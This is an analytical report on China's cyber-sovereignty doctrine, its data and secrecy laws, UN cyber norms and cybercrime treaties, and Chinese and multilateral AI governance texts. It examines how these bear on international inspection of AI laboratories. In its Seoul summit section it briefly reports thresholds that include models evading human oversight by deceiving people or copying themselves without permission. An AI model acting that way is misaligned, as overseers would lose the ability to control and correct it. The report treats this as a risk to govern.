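A state also has four obligations. It must not enter another country's cyber infrastructure without permission, or engage in surveillance, theft or sabotage. It must not interfere in another country's internal affairs. It must not knowingly let its territory be used for cyber activities that undermine other countries' security. And it must protect the lawful rights of people and organisations in its own jurisdiction.

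The first version listed only rights. The main changes since then concern obligations and conduct across borders:

| Version | Institutions | Obligations | Conduct outside the state's territory | Entering foreign networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2019) | 3 | No separate list | The state may ask the other country for judicial help | No specific ban |
| 2.0 (2020) | 3, and 6 more as joint publishers | Four | The state may claim jurisdiction if it has a genuine and substantial connection | Needs permission for critical networks and systems tied to national interests |
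| 3.0 (2021) | 8 | Four | Same claim | Needs permission for any cyber infrastructure |
| 4.0 (2023) | 11 | Four | Same claim | Same rule |

The second version of Wuhan University's *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020) claims jurisdiction over some conduct abroad but also condemns other countries for "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for American laws that reach foreigners. The two positions are compatible if the Chinese claims are narrower than the American ones, as the paper implies by requiring them to be "necessary and reasonable". But it does not say who decides whether conduct abroad has a genuine connection to the state claiming jurisdiction.

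The third version relies more on legal argument. Wuhan University listed a ten-member expert group led by the law professor Huang Zhixiong, with one member from a British university, and added a section declaring sovereignty in cyberspace a legally binding rule. On this view, a state that enters another's networks without authorisation acts unlawfully even if it coerces nobody, which is a lower threshold than the *Nicaragua* test for intervention. Several Western governments take a similar view, and the third version quotes the Netherlands and Germany in support.

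In the fourth version, Wuhan University and its partners applied the doctrine to new subjects, including AI, satellite internet and "decoupling", the separation of supply chains between rival countries. They called for international AI mechanisms open to all, and asked countries not to take data directly from companies in another country "without legal permission".

The papers are the work of scholars and do not bind the Chinese government, so a Chinese negotiator could disown any sentence in them. They are still a fair guide to official thinking. Foreign researchers generally describe the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations as an arm of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main intelligence service, and the Academy of Social Sciences, which joined later, is a state body. The government has also adopted the papers' central legal claim, telling a UN working group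 in 2021 that state sovereignty in cyberspace is legally binding.

The doctrine does not rule out inspections. It bans entering another country's systems without permission, and a country can give permission by treaty. The duty not to let one's territory be used to harm other countries could also support a rule on dangerous AI. A government that knew a laboratory on its territory was running a model built to attack foreign networks would breach that duty by doing nothing. However, the duty covers only what a government knowingly allows, and the doctrine gives outsiders no way to find out what a government knows.

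### The laws that restrict foreign access

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, gives these claims practical force. It lists the protection of sovereignty in cyberspace among its purposes. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and telecommunications networks, must store in China the personal information and important data they collect there, and they need a security assessment before sending it abroad. Network operators must also give technical support to the police and state security agencies, so Chinese authorities can obtain records that foreign authorities cannot.

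China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to support research, build computing infrastructure, and improve risk monitoring and safety oversight. The amendment also raised fines and widened the law's reach abroad. It left AI oversight to Chinese authorities and created no procedure for foreign inspectors.

Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, governs requests for data from foreign judicial and law enforcement bodies. Chinese authorities handle these requests according to Chinese law and China's treaties, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. No organisation or individual in China may give such a body data stored in the country without approval from the competent Chinese authority. A company that hands over data without approval faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan,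 or up to 5 million and the possible loss of its licence if the consequences are serious. Article 36 does not name the competent authority or set a deadline for its decision.

Secrecy law can block access entirely. Under the Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, secrets may include information on defence, foreign affairs, the economy, and science and technology. Government bodies have wide discretion over what to classify. Unlawfully giving secrets to a foreign organisation is a crime that can be punished by life imprisonment, or by death if the harm is particularly grave.

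### An example: a request for training logs

Suppose a foreign inspector asks a private AI laboratory in Hangzhou for the logs of a large training run. They show when the run took place, how many chips it used and how the model improved. The inspector wants to check that the run stayed below an agreed limit on compute. The laboratory is willing to help, but its lawyers would have to consider several approvals:

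- If the inspector works for a foreign court, police force or regulator with enforcement powers, the laboratory needs approval under Article 36, however harmless the logs are. An inspector from an international organisation does not clearly fall under the article, because such a body is neither a foreign court nor obviously a law enforcement agency. A cautious company would ask anyway.
- If the run was part of a military or other classified project, the logs may be state secrets, and only the state can authorise their release.
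- If officials have told the laboratory that the logs count as important data, or have published rules to that effect, it needs a security assessment from the Cyberspace Administration before sending them abroad. Letting someone abroad read the files remotely also counts as sending them. Since March 2024, companies have not had to treat data as important without such a notice, so ordinary logs may escape this step.
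- If the logs contain users' conversations, the rules on personal information apply. If they reveal technology on China's export-control lists, the laboratory may also need a licence.

Perhaps only the first of these applies to a simple chip count. More detailed requests are harder, because the records that best show what a model can do are also the most likely to contain secrets, personal data or controlled technology.

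A treaty could supply most of these approvals in advance. Article 36 already directs officials to follow China's treaties, so a treaty could name the authority, list the records an inspector may see and set a time limit. If the treaty conflicted with Chinese law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress would have to ratify it under China's rules on treaty-making. The committee can also amend most of the laws concerned. Once China had ratified the treaty, the general law of treaties would bar it from citing its own legislation to excuse non-compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a working precedent, since international inspectors already visit Chinese chemical plants under it.

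Secrecy would be the hardest part to settle. Unless the treaty said otherwise, officials could classify the logs after an inspector asked for them. The drafters would need something like the managed access rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which protect only secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

China and another government could still agree to exchange data without a treaty, because Article 36 also allows for reciprocity. The laws restrict informal arrangements most. A Chinese laboratory cannot safely open its records to a foreign regulator without involving its government from the start, even if both sides want this and nobody in Beijing objects to AI safety.

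### Censorship and the reply to it

Critics see the doctrine mainly as a defence of censorship. When Xi spoke at Wuzhen in 2015, rights groups objected that China was only trying to justify its own control online, according to the German broadcaster DW's *China defends national sovereignty in cyberspace* (2015). The 2010 white paper is good evidence for their view, because its claim to sovereignty is in the same chapter as the list of banned content. In it, the government also promised freedom of speech online and called its system of regulation "consistent with international practices". *Government White Paper on Internet Claims Free Speech Protected* (2010), from the CECC, an American congressional commission that monitors human rights in China, highlighted both claims.

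Chinese scholars reply that every state governs the internet in its territory, but Western countries object only when China does. Much of this is true. Tai and Zhu cite European limits on Nazi symbols online and the American CLOUD Act, which can require companies in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. Article 36 also has Western counterparts. Under European Union data protection law, a foreign court order to hand over personal data generally has no effect by itself unless an international agreement supports it. Article 36 is broader because it covers all kinds of data.

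Wang (2020), in *Cyber Sovereignty at Its Boldest*, accepts that democracies also exercise sovereign control and compares China's level of control with theirs. She examines the internet's physical equipment, the systems that direct its traffic (such as domain names), and the content users see. China controls all three strictly, but Wang finds that the most important difference is in content, where the government censors speech to protect its political and ideological security. Tai and Zhu similarly place China near the extreme end of the range of state control.

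The Chinese reply successfully defends a state's authority to impose such bans. It does not answer the complaint about how China uses that authority, because a ban on Nazi symbols is much narrower than a ban on whatever damages the honour of the state.

China's 2023 rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". An AI inspector who examined training data could see which political material a company had censored, and the government may want to keep that private even if the model is harmless. Inspecting only chips and compute would avoid this problem.

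### Chinese laws that reach abroad

Several of China's own laws apply beyond its borders. The Data Security Law imposes legal liability for data processing abroad that harms China's national security, its public interest or the lawful rights of its citizens. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 covers foreign companies that handle the data of people in China to sell to them or analyse their behaviour. The original Cybersecurity Law allowed the authorities to freeze the assets of foreigners who seriously damaged China's critical infrastructure. Since January 2026, this power has also covered foreign activities that endanger China's cyber security more generally, if the consequences are serious.

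These provisions weaken any general objection to laws with effects across borders. Chinese lawyers can answer that making a law about conduct abroad differs from sending officials abroad to enforce it. The Wuhan University papers broadly take this position, since they say a state may seek other countries' help to exercise its jurisdiction. By the same reasoning, China could accept an AI rule that applied to Chinese laboratories while insisting that no foreign official enforce it in China without its consent.

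## How sovereignty claims shaped United Nations cyber rules, 2011 to 2026

China began trying to write sovereignty into UN cyber rules in 2011, a year after its white paper, and governments have argued ever since about what states may do to each other's networks. These talks are the closest precedent for what China and other sovereignty-minded governments might sign on AI, because malicious software and AI models are both easy to copy and hide, and private companies own most of the equipment in both fields. Negotiators also faced the problems of attribution, or establishing who is responsible for an incident, and of checking that states keep their promises. AI rules would raise the same problems.

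### The 2011 code of conduct

In September 2011 the UN ambassadors of China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a code of conduct for information security. Their *Letter dated 12 September 2011 from the Permanent Representatives* (Li, Churkin and colleagues, 2011) presented it as a possible General Assembly resolution. States that joined would pledge not to use information technology for hostile acts or to spread "information weapons". They would also pledge to help each other curb information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or that undermines another country's stability or its "spiritual and cultural environment". A government could have used this second pledge to treat foreign news and criticism as a security threat.

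In another pledge, on supply chains, states were to prevent other states from using their own core technologies to undermine a country's independent control of its information technology. China made much the same complaint about AI fifteen years later.

Joining the code was voluntary, and the four sponsoring governments included nothing on attribution, reporting or compliance. Members were to settle disputes peacefully, but the code named no body to hear them. According to Citizen Lab's *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (2015), Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined the four governments in sponsoring a revised version in January 2015. The General Assembly adopted neither version.

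### What the experts agreed, and where they stopped

The UN had more success with small groups of government experts, who wrote their reports by consensus. The group that reported in 2013 had members from fifteen countries, including China, Russia, the United States, India and Egypt. They agreed that international law applies to cyberspace, which Western governments wanted. They also agreed that sovereignty applies to what states do there and to their jurisdiction over infrastructure on their territory, which mattered more to China and Russia. They mainly described the problem of attribution, warning in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* that attackers can easily conceal malicious activity and that identifying a specific perpetrator can be difficult.

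The next group, of twenty countries, agreed on eleven voluntary norms in 2015. For example, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber activity. The United Nations' *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2015) also advised states to weigh all relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of attribution. Elsewhere, the report cautioned that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to justify blaming its government, and that states should substantiate any accusation of wrongful acts.

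The second caution is now the most disputed sentence in this field. The experts did not say how much proof is enough, who should see it or who should judge it. Russia treats the sentence as a requirement to produce evidence, while the United States and several of its allies hold that international law does not require them to publish any. The experts also did not create a way to check whether states follow the norms.

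A new group of 25 countries failed to agree on a report in 2017. The United States wanted the report to spell out how self-defence, the laws of war and countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state may take in response to another state's wrong, apply to cyber operations. The 2015 experts had listed the main principles of the laws of war, such as distinction and proportionality, without naming that body of law. Cuba's expert objected publicly that going further would legitimise military action and unilateral punishment, and China and Russia had similar reservations.

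The dispute was partly about attribution. A right to strike back is most useful to a state that can identify its attacker, and countries with few forensic experts would have to rely on a powerful country to tell them who attacked them. China and Pakistan had made the same argument about American satellites in the test-ban talks.

### From temporary groups to a permanent forum

In 2018 the General Assembly created two processes, an expert group proposed by the United States and a working group proposed by Russia and open to all UN members. Both reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms. A second open working group followed, and developing countries that had never sat in an expert group could now take part.

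The second working group produced a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about an incident, and a voluntary checklist of steps for following the norms. Both are useful, but each government decides for itself whether to answer a question or fill in the checklist. The group adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025, after four years of work. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, counts the agreement on a "permanent mechanism" as a major outcome of the report.

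While members were still negotiating the permanent forum, China asked for future talks to give priority to data security, supply chains and "attribution evidence". Wang (2025), in *Remarks by Mr. Wang Lei, Head of Chinese Delegation*, compared the cyber norms to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as frameworks of rules created from scratch that members must then uphold and develop. He also suggested that 27 years of UN cyber talks could serve as a model for governing other emerging fields. His comparison leaves out the inspections that the treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept, an important part of the nuclear system that the cyber norms lack.

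The same gap weakens the case for demanding evidence. Much of the proof of a cyberattack is in server logs in the country it came from, where the government controls access to them. If accusers must meet a high standard of proof but the accused need not open any records, the rule mostly protects the accused. China could answer that false accusations also do harm, and that a rule on evidence would protect every country equally. But the rule would help victims only if it also included a duty to share records.

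### The first session of the Global Mechanism

The permanent forum, called the Global Mechanism, held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. It works in five-year cycles of yearly meetings followed by a review conference. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) describes the forum's consensus rule as a de facto veto for every state. The forum's two smaller groups, one for specific security problems and one for helping countries build skills, are due to meet for the first time in December.

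Members disagreed about attribution immediately. According to the automatic transcripts of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the United States announced that it would name the states and groups behind attacks on other members and impose "a heavy price" on the states. Russia rejected accusations from several countries as fabricated. It cited a General Assembly resolution that repeats the 2015 wording on substantiating accusations, and complained that no accuser had given it evidence or used the contact directory. Iran wanted the forum to treat "fabricated attribution" as a threat in its own right.

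Cuba made the most ambitious proposal. According to a United Nations transcript, it asked for a binding treaty and wanted the multilateral system to determine the origin of incidents impartially. That would require an investigating body with access to records in many countries. But Cuba also wanted any exchange of information to respect national law and the secrecy of states' capabilities, which would let a government withhold the records investigators needed.

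The African Group, which speaks for most of the continent, backed voluntary reports on how states carry out the norms, but proposed no stronger way to check compliance. It stressed that each state may decide how to implement the norms according to its own policy and capacity.

Members also disagreed about procedure. China objected to letting the chair choose the smaller groups' topics based on which seemed to have the most support, saying this would turn consensus into a kind of voting. It also said that no UN cyber process had ever appointed facilitators without consensus. The African Group, by contrast, welcomed the four facilitators, who came from Egypt, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Australia.

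Any state can block a company or civil society group from attending the forum without giving a reason. States blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied. China has long defended this right to object, but Estonia, with the support of all EU members, has also used it against a Russian security company that the EU accuses of supporting Russian cyber operations. A technical body on AI with the same rule could lose the researchers it most needed, whichever side objected.

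### Where developing countries part from China and Russia

Developing countries support much of what China says about sovereignty, but many disagree with China and Russia about what should follow from it.

The first difference is over new treaties. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian account, reports that Russia used the July session to press for binding agreements. Cuba agreed. The Pacific Islands Forum, which includes Australia and New Zealand as well as small island states, warned against moving too quickly. According to a United Nations transcript, the Forum argued that countries need lawyers who can apply the existing rules before they can judge whether those rules have gaps. The United States went further and called a binding agreement "impossible" while some members were attacking others.

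States also disagree about the laws of war. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Egypt, Ghana, Mexico and Senegal joined a group of 33 mostly European states that wants the forum to discuss how these laws apply to cyber operations. The group regretted that the 2025 report did not mention the laws explicitly. The African Group also affirms that they apply, along with sovereignty and non-intervention. China and Russia have been much more cautious, arguing that such discussion could make cyber warfare seem acceptable.

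Some small countries have also begun to publicly attribute cyberattacks. Tonga, together with Australia and New Zealand, blamed an affiliate of a known ransomware group for an attack that had encrypted Tonga's health records. Accusing criminals carried less diplomatic risk than accusing a government would have. Even so, Tonga chose to work with partners that had the necessary skills rather than wait for an international body.

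These positions are only partly pro-Western. The African Group wants states to keep leading the forum, and Algeria warned that concentrating advanced AI cyber capabilities in a few hands would turn the digital divide into a security divide. On cyber rules, developing countries most often ask for training, money and technical help.

### Two treaties on evidence held abroad

Cybercrime treaties are better evidence than voluntary norms of what governments will sign, because they impose legal duties and cover how to obtain records held in another country, a problem AI inspectors would also face.

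Police normally ask the other country's authorities for such records, and this can take months. Article 32(b) of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, lets police skip this request in some cases. Police in one member state may use a computer in their own country to access data stored in another, without that state's permission, if they have the lawful and voluntary consent of a person with legal authority to disclose it. For example, if a suspect arrested in Brazil agrees to open an email account stored in Chile, Brazilian police may read the messages without asking or notifying Chile.

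Russia objected that a private person's consent should not replace a state's. It never signed the convention, although it was a member of the Council of Europe until 2022. An earlier American case helps explain its concern. In November 2000 FBI agents lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with a fake job interview, recorded their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. Russia's security service later opened a criminal case against one of the agents.

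That operation would not have met the terms of Article 32(b), since the hackers had not consented. The article also applies only to data stored in another member state, so Russia and China can avoid it by staying out of the convention. In 2014 the convention's committee added that internet companies usually cannot consent for their users. The objection is therefore stronger in principle than in practice, but the principle matters for AI because a similar rule would let a Chinese laboratory show its training logs to a foreign regulator without the approval that Article 36 of China's Data Security Law can require.

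Russia wanted a new treaty under the UN, and in 2019 the General Assembly voted to start negotiations by 79 votes to 60, with 33 abstentions. It adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime without a vote in December 2024. The two treaties compare as follows:

| Subject | Budapest Convention (2001) | UN Convention against Cybercrime (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | No general clause | Article 5 requires respect for sovereign equality, territorial integrity and non-intervention. It gives no state a right to perform official functions on another's territory that are reserved for that state's authorities |
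| Data stored in another member state | Article 32(b) allows access with the consent of a person entitled to disclose the data | No equivalent; under Article 44 a state asks the other state to obtain the data |
| Orders to people and companies at home | Article 18 covers data they possess or control | Article 27 is similar |
| Crimes that justify a request for electronic evidence | Any criminal offence | The offences in the convention, and crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
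| Grounds for refusing a request | Article 27 lists political offences and harm to sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests, where no other treaty governs the request | Article 40 lists similar harm, and a state also need not help punish someone for, among other things, race, religion or political opinions |
| Review of compliance | A committee of members assesses how they apply the convention | A conference of members reviews how they carry it out |

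The UN treaty is closer to the Chinese and Russian position on access to data, but negotiators took the wording of its sovereignty clause from earlier UN conventions on organised crime and corruption, which the United States has joined. Both cybercrime treaties also let a state refuse a request on grounds of sovereignty, and that state decides whether the grounds apply. A government that requested AI records on these terms would depend on the goodwill of the state it was checking.

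However, the clause on domestic orders lets a government order a company on its territory to hand over data that the company controls, and neither treaty limits such orders to data stored in that country. A state could therefore obtain some of a foreign AI developer's records without sending anyone abroad, if the developer has a local office.

Developing countries were again divided. Argentina, Brazil, Ghana, Nigeria, the Philippines and Senegal had already joined the Budapest Convention, which includes Article 32(b). India stayed out, partly because it had no role in drafting it. Russia proposed that the UN treaty cover crimes such as extremism and incitement to subversion, but the final list is much shorter. Iran tried to remove a clause that forbids reading the treaty as permission to suppress human rights. The attempt failed by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions, so many developing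 countries that favoured a UN treaty also wanted safeguards in it.

The convention had 72 signatories by the end of its signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, including China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Britain and the European Union. The United States and India did not sign there. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification, and at the end of 2025 it was still far from 40 ratifications.

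### China's position paper and digital sovereignty

During the July 2026 session, China submitted a paper that introduced digital sovereignty, which its foreign ministry presented as a new principle following cyber sovereignty. In its passage on digital sovereignty, the ministry's *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) sets out each country's right to choose its own path for developing digital technology, including AI, and its right to choose AI technologies, products and services that suit its national conditions without being forced to "take sides". The paper does not formally define the term.

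Cyber sovereignty, as Xi described it at Wuzhen, was mainly about a government's authority over networks within its borders. The new principle adds a claim about trade, that countries should be free to buy Chinese AI even when the United States would prefer they did not. In the same passage, China opposes technological monopolies, "exclusionary arrangements" and the deliberate severing of supply chains. This offer is attractive to developing countries because they give up nothing by accepting it.

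China has not explained how far the freedom to choose extends. A government that banned Chinese equipment from its telecommunications network would also be choosing technology independently, but China might well call the ban an exclusionary arrangement. A government could also claim a sovereign right to use a dangerous model that most countries had agreed to keep off the market.

China asks states not to use cyberattacks to sabotage each other's critical infrastructure, and its examples include the defence industry as well as energy, transport and finance. The paper does not mention attribution, although China had asked during the working group's talks for work on attribution evidence. It also does not propose a way to investigate a suspected breach.

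The passages on AI are more specific. China asks for global standards and a global system "for testing and assessing the risk levels of AI large models". It also wants governments to lead, with companies and other groups taking part, and says that private governance should not replace state governance. Wang had explained the reason for this last point in Geneva two months earlier, in *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei* (2026). An American company had built a model with exceptional cyber capabilities and let only a small group of companies and institutions test it. Wang objected that this replaced national rules with corporate ones and left every country's networks at risk. He wanted the Global Mechanism to put AI's effect on cybersecurity on its agenda.

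Other governments disagree about how much of AI policy the UN cyber forum should cover. Türkiye suggested that it consider shared risk assessments, voluntary safeguards for powerful models and the exchange of information about AI incidents. New Zealand and Estonia wanted it to discuss only AI's effect on cyber threats, because other UN talks deal with AI governance. The forum's chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, also co-chairs one of those talks, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

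The proposed testing system goes further than China's proposals in the 2011 code, which included no method of assessment. It could mean an international body that examines models, or only a common standard that each government applies to its own companies. The paper does not specify which. China would find a common standard much easier to reconcile with its laws on data and secrets.

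## What China's 2023 AI initiative says and what it signed, 2023 to 2024

China called for AI testing in its Global AI Governance Initiative (GAIGI), nearly three years before it asked for a global system to test AI models. Xi Jinping announced GAIGI in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at a forum for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. Britain was due to host the first AI Safety Summit two weeks later.

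The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (GAIGI; Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) is a short, non-binding statement of principles, with eleven unnumbered clauses in the official English text. In the introduction, China puts "equal emphasis on development and security" and invites companies, research institutes and individuals to help govern AI alongside governments. China does not propose a treaty in GAIGI, so any account of what a clause would mean for a treaty is an inference.

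### The sovereignty clause

In the second clause, on sovereignty, China asks those who provide AI products and services to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and strictly obey their laws. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order", or endanger their sovereignty.

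Both sentences are about AI that affects another country, such as a chatbot sold in Kenya by a foreign company or a propaganda campaign run there by a foreign government. They do not cover how a country develops AI at home or whether foreign officials may check it. None of the eleven clauses mentions or forbids international inspection or verification.

The Chinese text is slightly stricter than the official English version. It appears in Lang, Li, Lu and colleagues' *Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance* (2024), a set of commentaries from a state-run academic website. In Chinese, providers must also accept the legal jurisdiction of the countries they supply, which the English version omits. The second sentence is narrower in Chinese, because it condemns using an *advantage* in AI technology to interfere, which implies the leading countries.

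The duty to accept foreign jurisdiction also applies to Chinese exporters. Kenya could cite it to demand records from a Chinese company about a service the company sells in Kenya. A treaty could similarly let each state check the AI products on its own market. These checks would not cover the most capable models until their developers released them.

The older doctrine of cyber sovereignty, which includes a right to independence, would give a Chinese negotiator more support for keeping inspectors out than this clause does. Lang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, comes closer to that argument in a commentary on GAIGI, which calls each country's AI policy a matter for its own sovereignty. But Lang adds that countries need to combine their policies and agree on a unified standard if global governance is to work better.

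### Clauses that narrow the choice of design

Under the fourth clause, all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". A treaty that let only the United States and China train frontier models would break this principle by dividing countries into two classes, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. A ban on the same dangerous models in every country would be consistent with the principle. A cap on training compute is harder to judge because, even if it applied to every country from the same date, companies that had already trained models above the cap would keep their lead. Whether China considered that equal might depend on how far behind its own companies were.

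In the same clause, China opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". Under this wording, a group's purpose matters. An agreement to deny chips to outsiders would clearly be obstruction, but an agreement among a few countries on how to test models would not obviously obstruct anyone. Lu, of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, reads the objection more broadly. Lu's examples of exclusive arrangements include the AUKUS defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, and a working group on AI and human rights.

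The clause also matters for enforcement, because in it China objects to disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". A government that punished a violation by cutting off chips on its own would face this objection. The clause seems to leave room for penalties that the parties had agreed in advance, since those would not be unilateral. China already accepts agreed trade restrictions under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

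In the ninth clause, on procedure, China calls for "wide participation and consensus-based decision-making", a gradual approach, and full respect for differences in countries' policies and practices. If a treaty body took every decision by consensus, a government under suspicion could veto an inspection of itself. However, the clause is about how countries agree on AI governance in general, and it need not determine a treaty body's voting rules. China has accepted majority votes on inspections before, as in the test-ban treaty.

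Under a gradual approach, members would probably begin with the risk assessments and shared practices mentioned in the clause, and add stricter duties later. This would suit governments with little expertise, but it could be too slow if dangerous capabilities developed quickly. To respect policy differences, a treaty would probably set the result and let each state choose the method. For example, governments could agree to ban the release of any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, and each could choose its own laws to enforce the ban.

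### Clauses that leave room for checks

The fifth clause is the most useful for catastrophic-risk rules. In it, China calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with different management for different categories of AI. It also calls on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control and to build systems that "can be reviewed, monitored, and traced".

China does not define the risk levels or specify whether an international agency, a national regulator or the developer itself should do the testing. A treaty could build on the clause to set common tests and require records of large training runs. Records that let a Chinese regulator trace a run would be just as useful to a foreign inspector, but the clause gives foreign inspectors no right to see them.

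At least one Chinese commentator went further in the same set of commentaries. Quan Yan, a professor of journalism and communication in Guangdong, argued that AI governance needs verification tools to build trust between domestic and international participants, and that it cannot go deeper without them. Quan included hardware among these tools and suggested sharing technical data and expertise to encourage countries to take part. This argument is an academic's interpretation of GAIGI and does not commit the government, although it appeared on a state-run website.

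In the third clause, China asks countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups. A treaty could turn this into a duty to keep models that help build weapons away from such groups. That duty would conflict with the fourth clause, in which China calls for AI technologies to be made available "under open-source terms", because developers cannot take back a model's weights once they have published them. China does not say which clause should prevail. Testing models before release could reconcile the two if developers published the weights only of models below an agreed level of risk.

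The third clause also covers military AI, but China asks countries, especially major ones, only for a "prudent and responsible attitude", and inspectors could not measure compliance with that.

In the eleventh clause, China supports discussions within the UN framework "to establish an international institution to govern AI", which would co-ordinate work on development, security and governance. China endorses the discussions more firmly than any particular institution. A UN setting does not rule out inspections, since the IAEA carries them out and reports to the UN. In the same clause, China calls for more say for developing countries and equal rules for all, which would be hard to reconcile with an agency run by a few advanced countries.

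The other five clauses matter less for the design of a treaty. The first puts human wellbeing at the centre of AI development, the seventh opposes discrimination and the eighth calls for ethical review. The sixth opposes the illegal collection of personal information, so inspectors who wanted to read users' conversations would need legal authority. The tenth supports developing technologies for AI governance, which could include chip-monitoring devices, though China does not mention any.

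### Bletchley and Seoul

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology, to the British summit at Bletchley Park, according to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives*. On 1 November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government.

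Besides warning of catastrophic harm, the signatories affirmed that developers of unusually powerful AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. They also agreed to support an international network of safety research. China accepted much of its own initiative's testing clause in a forum that Britain had organised outside the UN, but the declaration left out China's complaints about supply chains and exclusive groups. The declaration also required little of China, since it created no mandatory tests for developers and no right to examine their models.

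On the second day, a smaller group discussed government testing of new frontier models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not China. The list does not show whether China declined or was left out, but the governments planned to work with others that had "aligned interests". Even within this group, each government was to ensure that models developed in its own country were externally evaluated under its own laws, and nobody proposed sending foreign inspectors.

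China took part in the next summit, the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, but did not sign its closing ministerial statement, as Landi (2024) reported in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*. Ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative backed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They agreed to help identify thresholds at which the risks of a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. Their examples were models that could meaningfully help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

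China may have been unwilling to accept the thresholds, which were more specific than anything in GAIGI or the Bletchley Declaration. But ministers had not yet set any numbers, and they again left external evaluations to the country where a model was developed. China may instead have objected to a small group setting thresholds for everyone, which would fit its preference for the UN, though any such objection had not stopped it from signing at Bletchley. Without a public explanation from China, its absence is weak evidence for either view.

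Support for the Seoul statement extended beyond Western countries to India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda. Brazil, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, was not on the list of supporters, and neither was China.

### Two UN resolutions and the Shanghai Declaration

China was more active in the General Assembly. The United States drafted the first resolution on AI and, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, consulted more than 120 countries on the text. The draft of 11 March 2024 had 55 sponsors, not including China. When the Assembly adopted it ten days later, it had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

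The UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) encouraged "internationally interoperable" ways to test AI systems for risks before anyone uses them. It also called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. The official English text of China's Global AI Governance Initiative (GAIGI) does not use the phrase "human rights".

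China led the second resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). It had more than 140 sponsors, including the United States according to Bloomberg (2024), which called the resolution largely symbolic. Members asked for training, finance, infrastructure and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" to help developing countries catch up. They mentioned reducing the risks of AI but did not call for risk testing, so the American resolution was closer than the Chinese one to GAIGI's testing clause.

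Both resolutions are non-binding and exclude military AI. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called them complementary but also attacked an American proposal to restrict investment in Chinese AI and chips. ABC News reported that he told reporters the proposal did not foster an inclusive business environment. The Chinese resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" environment, and the American one contains the same phrase. The two governments could agree on the wording while disagreeing about whether it covered investment controls.

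Days later, at its World AI Conference, China issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024). The text names no signatory countries, so it is better evidence of China's position than of international agreement. It repeats GAIGI's call for AI that people can review, monitor and trace. But it encourages countries to set up risk-testing systems "in light of their national conditions", which suggests that China had national systems in mind. Countries would co-operate by sharing policies and practices on testing, assessment and certification.

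The six texts protect national choice in different words:

| Text | Date | Support | Wording on national choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIGI | 18 October 2023 | China | "respect other countries' national sovereignty"; "full respect for differences in policies and practices" |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries, including China, and the EU | "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks" |
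| American-led UN resolution | 21 March 2024 | 123 co-sponsors, including China; adopted without a vote | "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches" |
| Seoul ministerial statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | "in our respective jurisdictions" |
| Chinese-led UN resolution | 1 July 2024 | More than 140 sponsors, including the United States; adopted by consensus | "national needs, policies and priorities" |
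| Shanghai Declaration | Published 5 July 2024 | No signatories named | "the right of all countries to independent development" |

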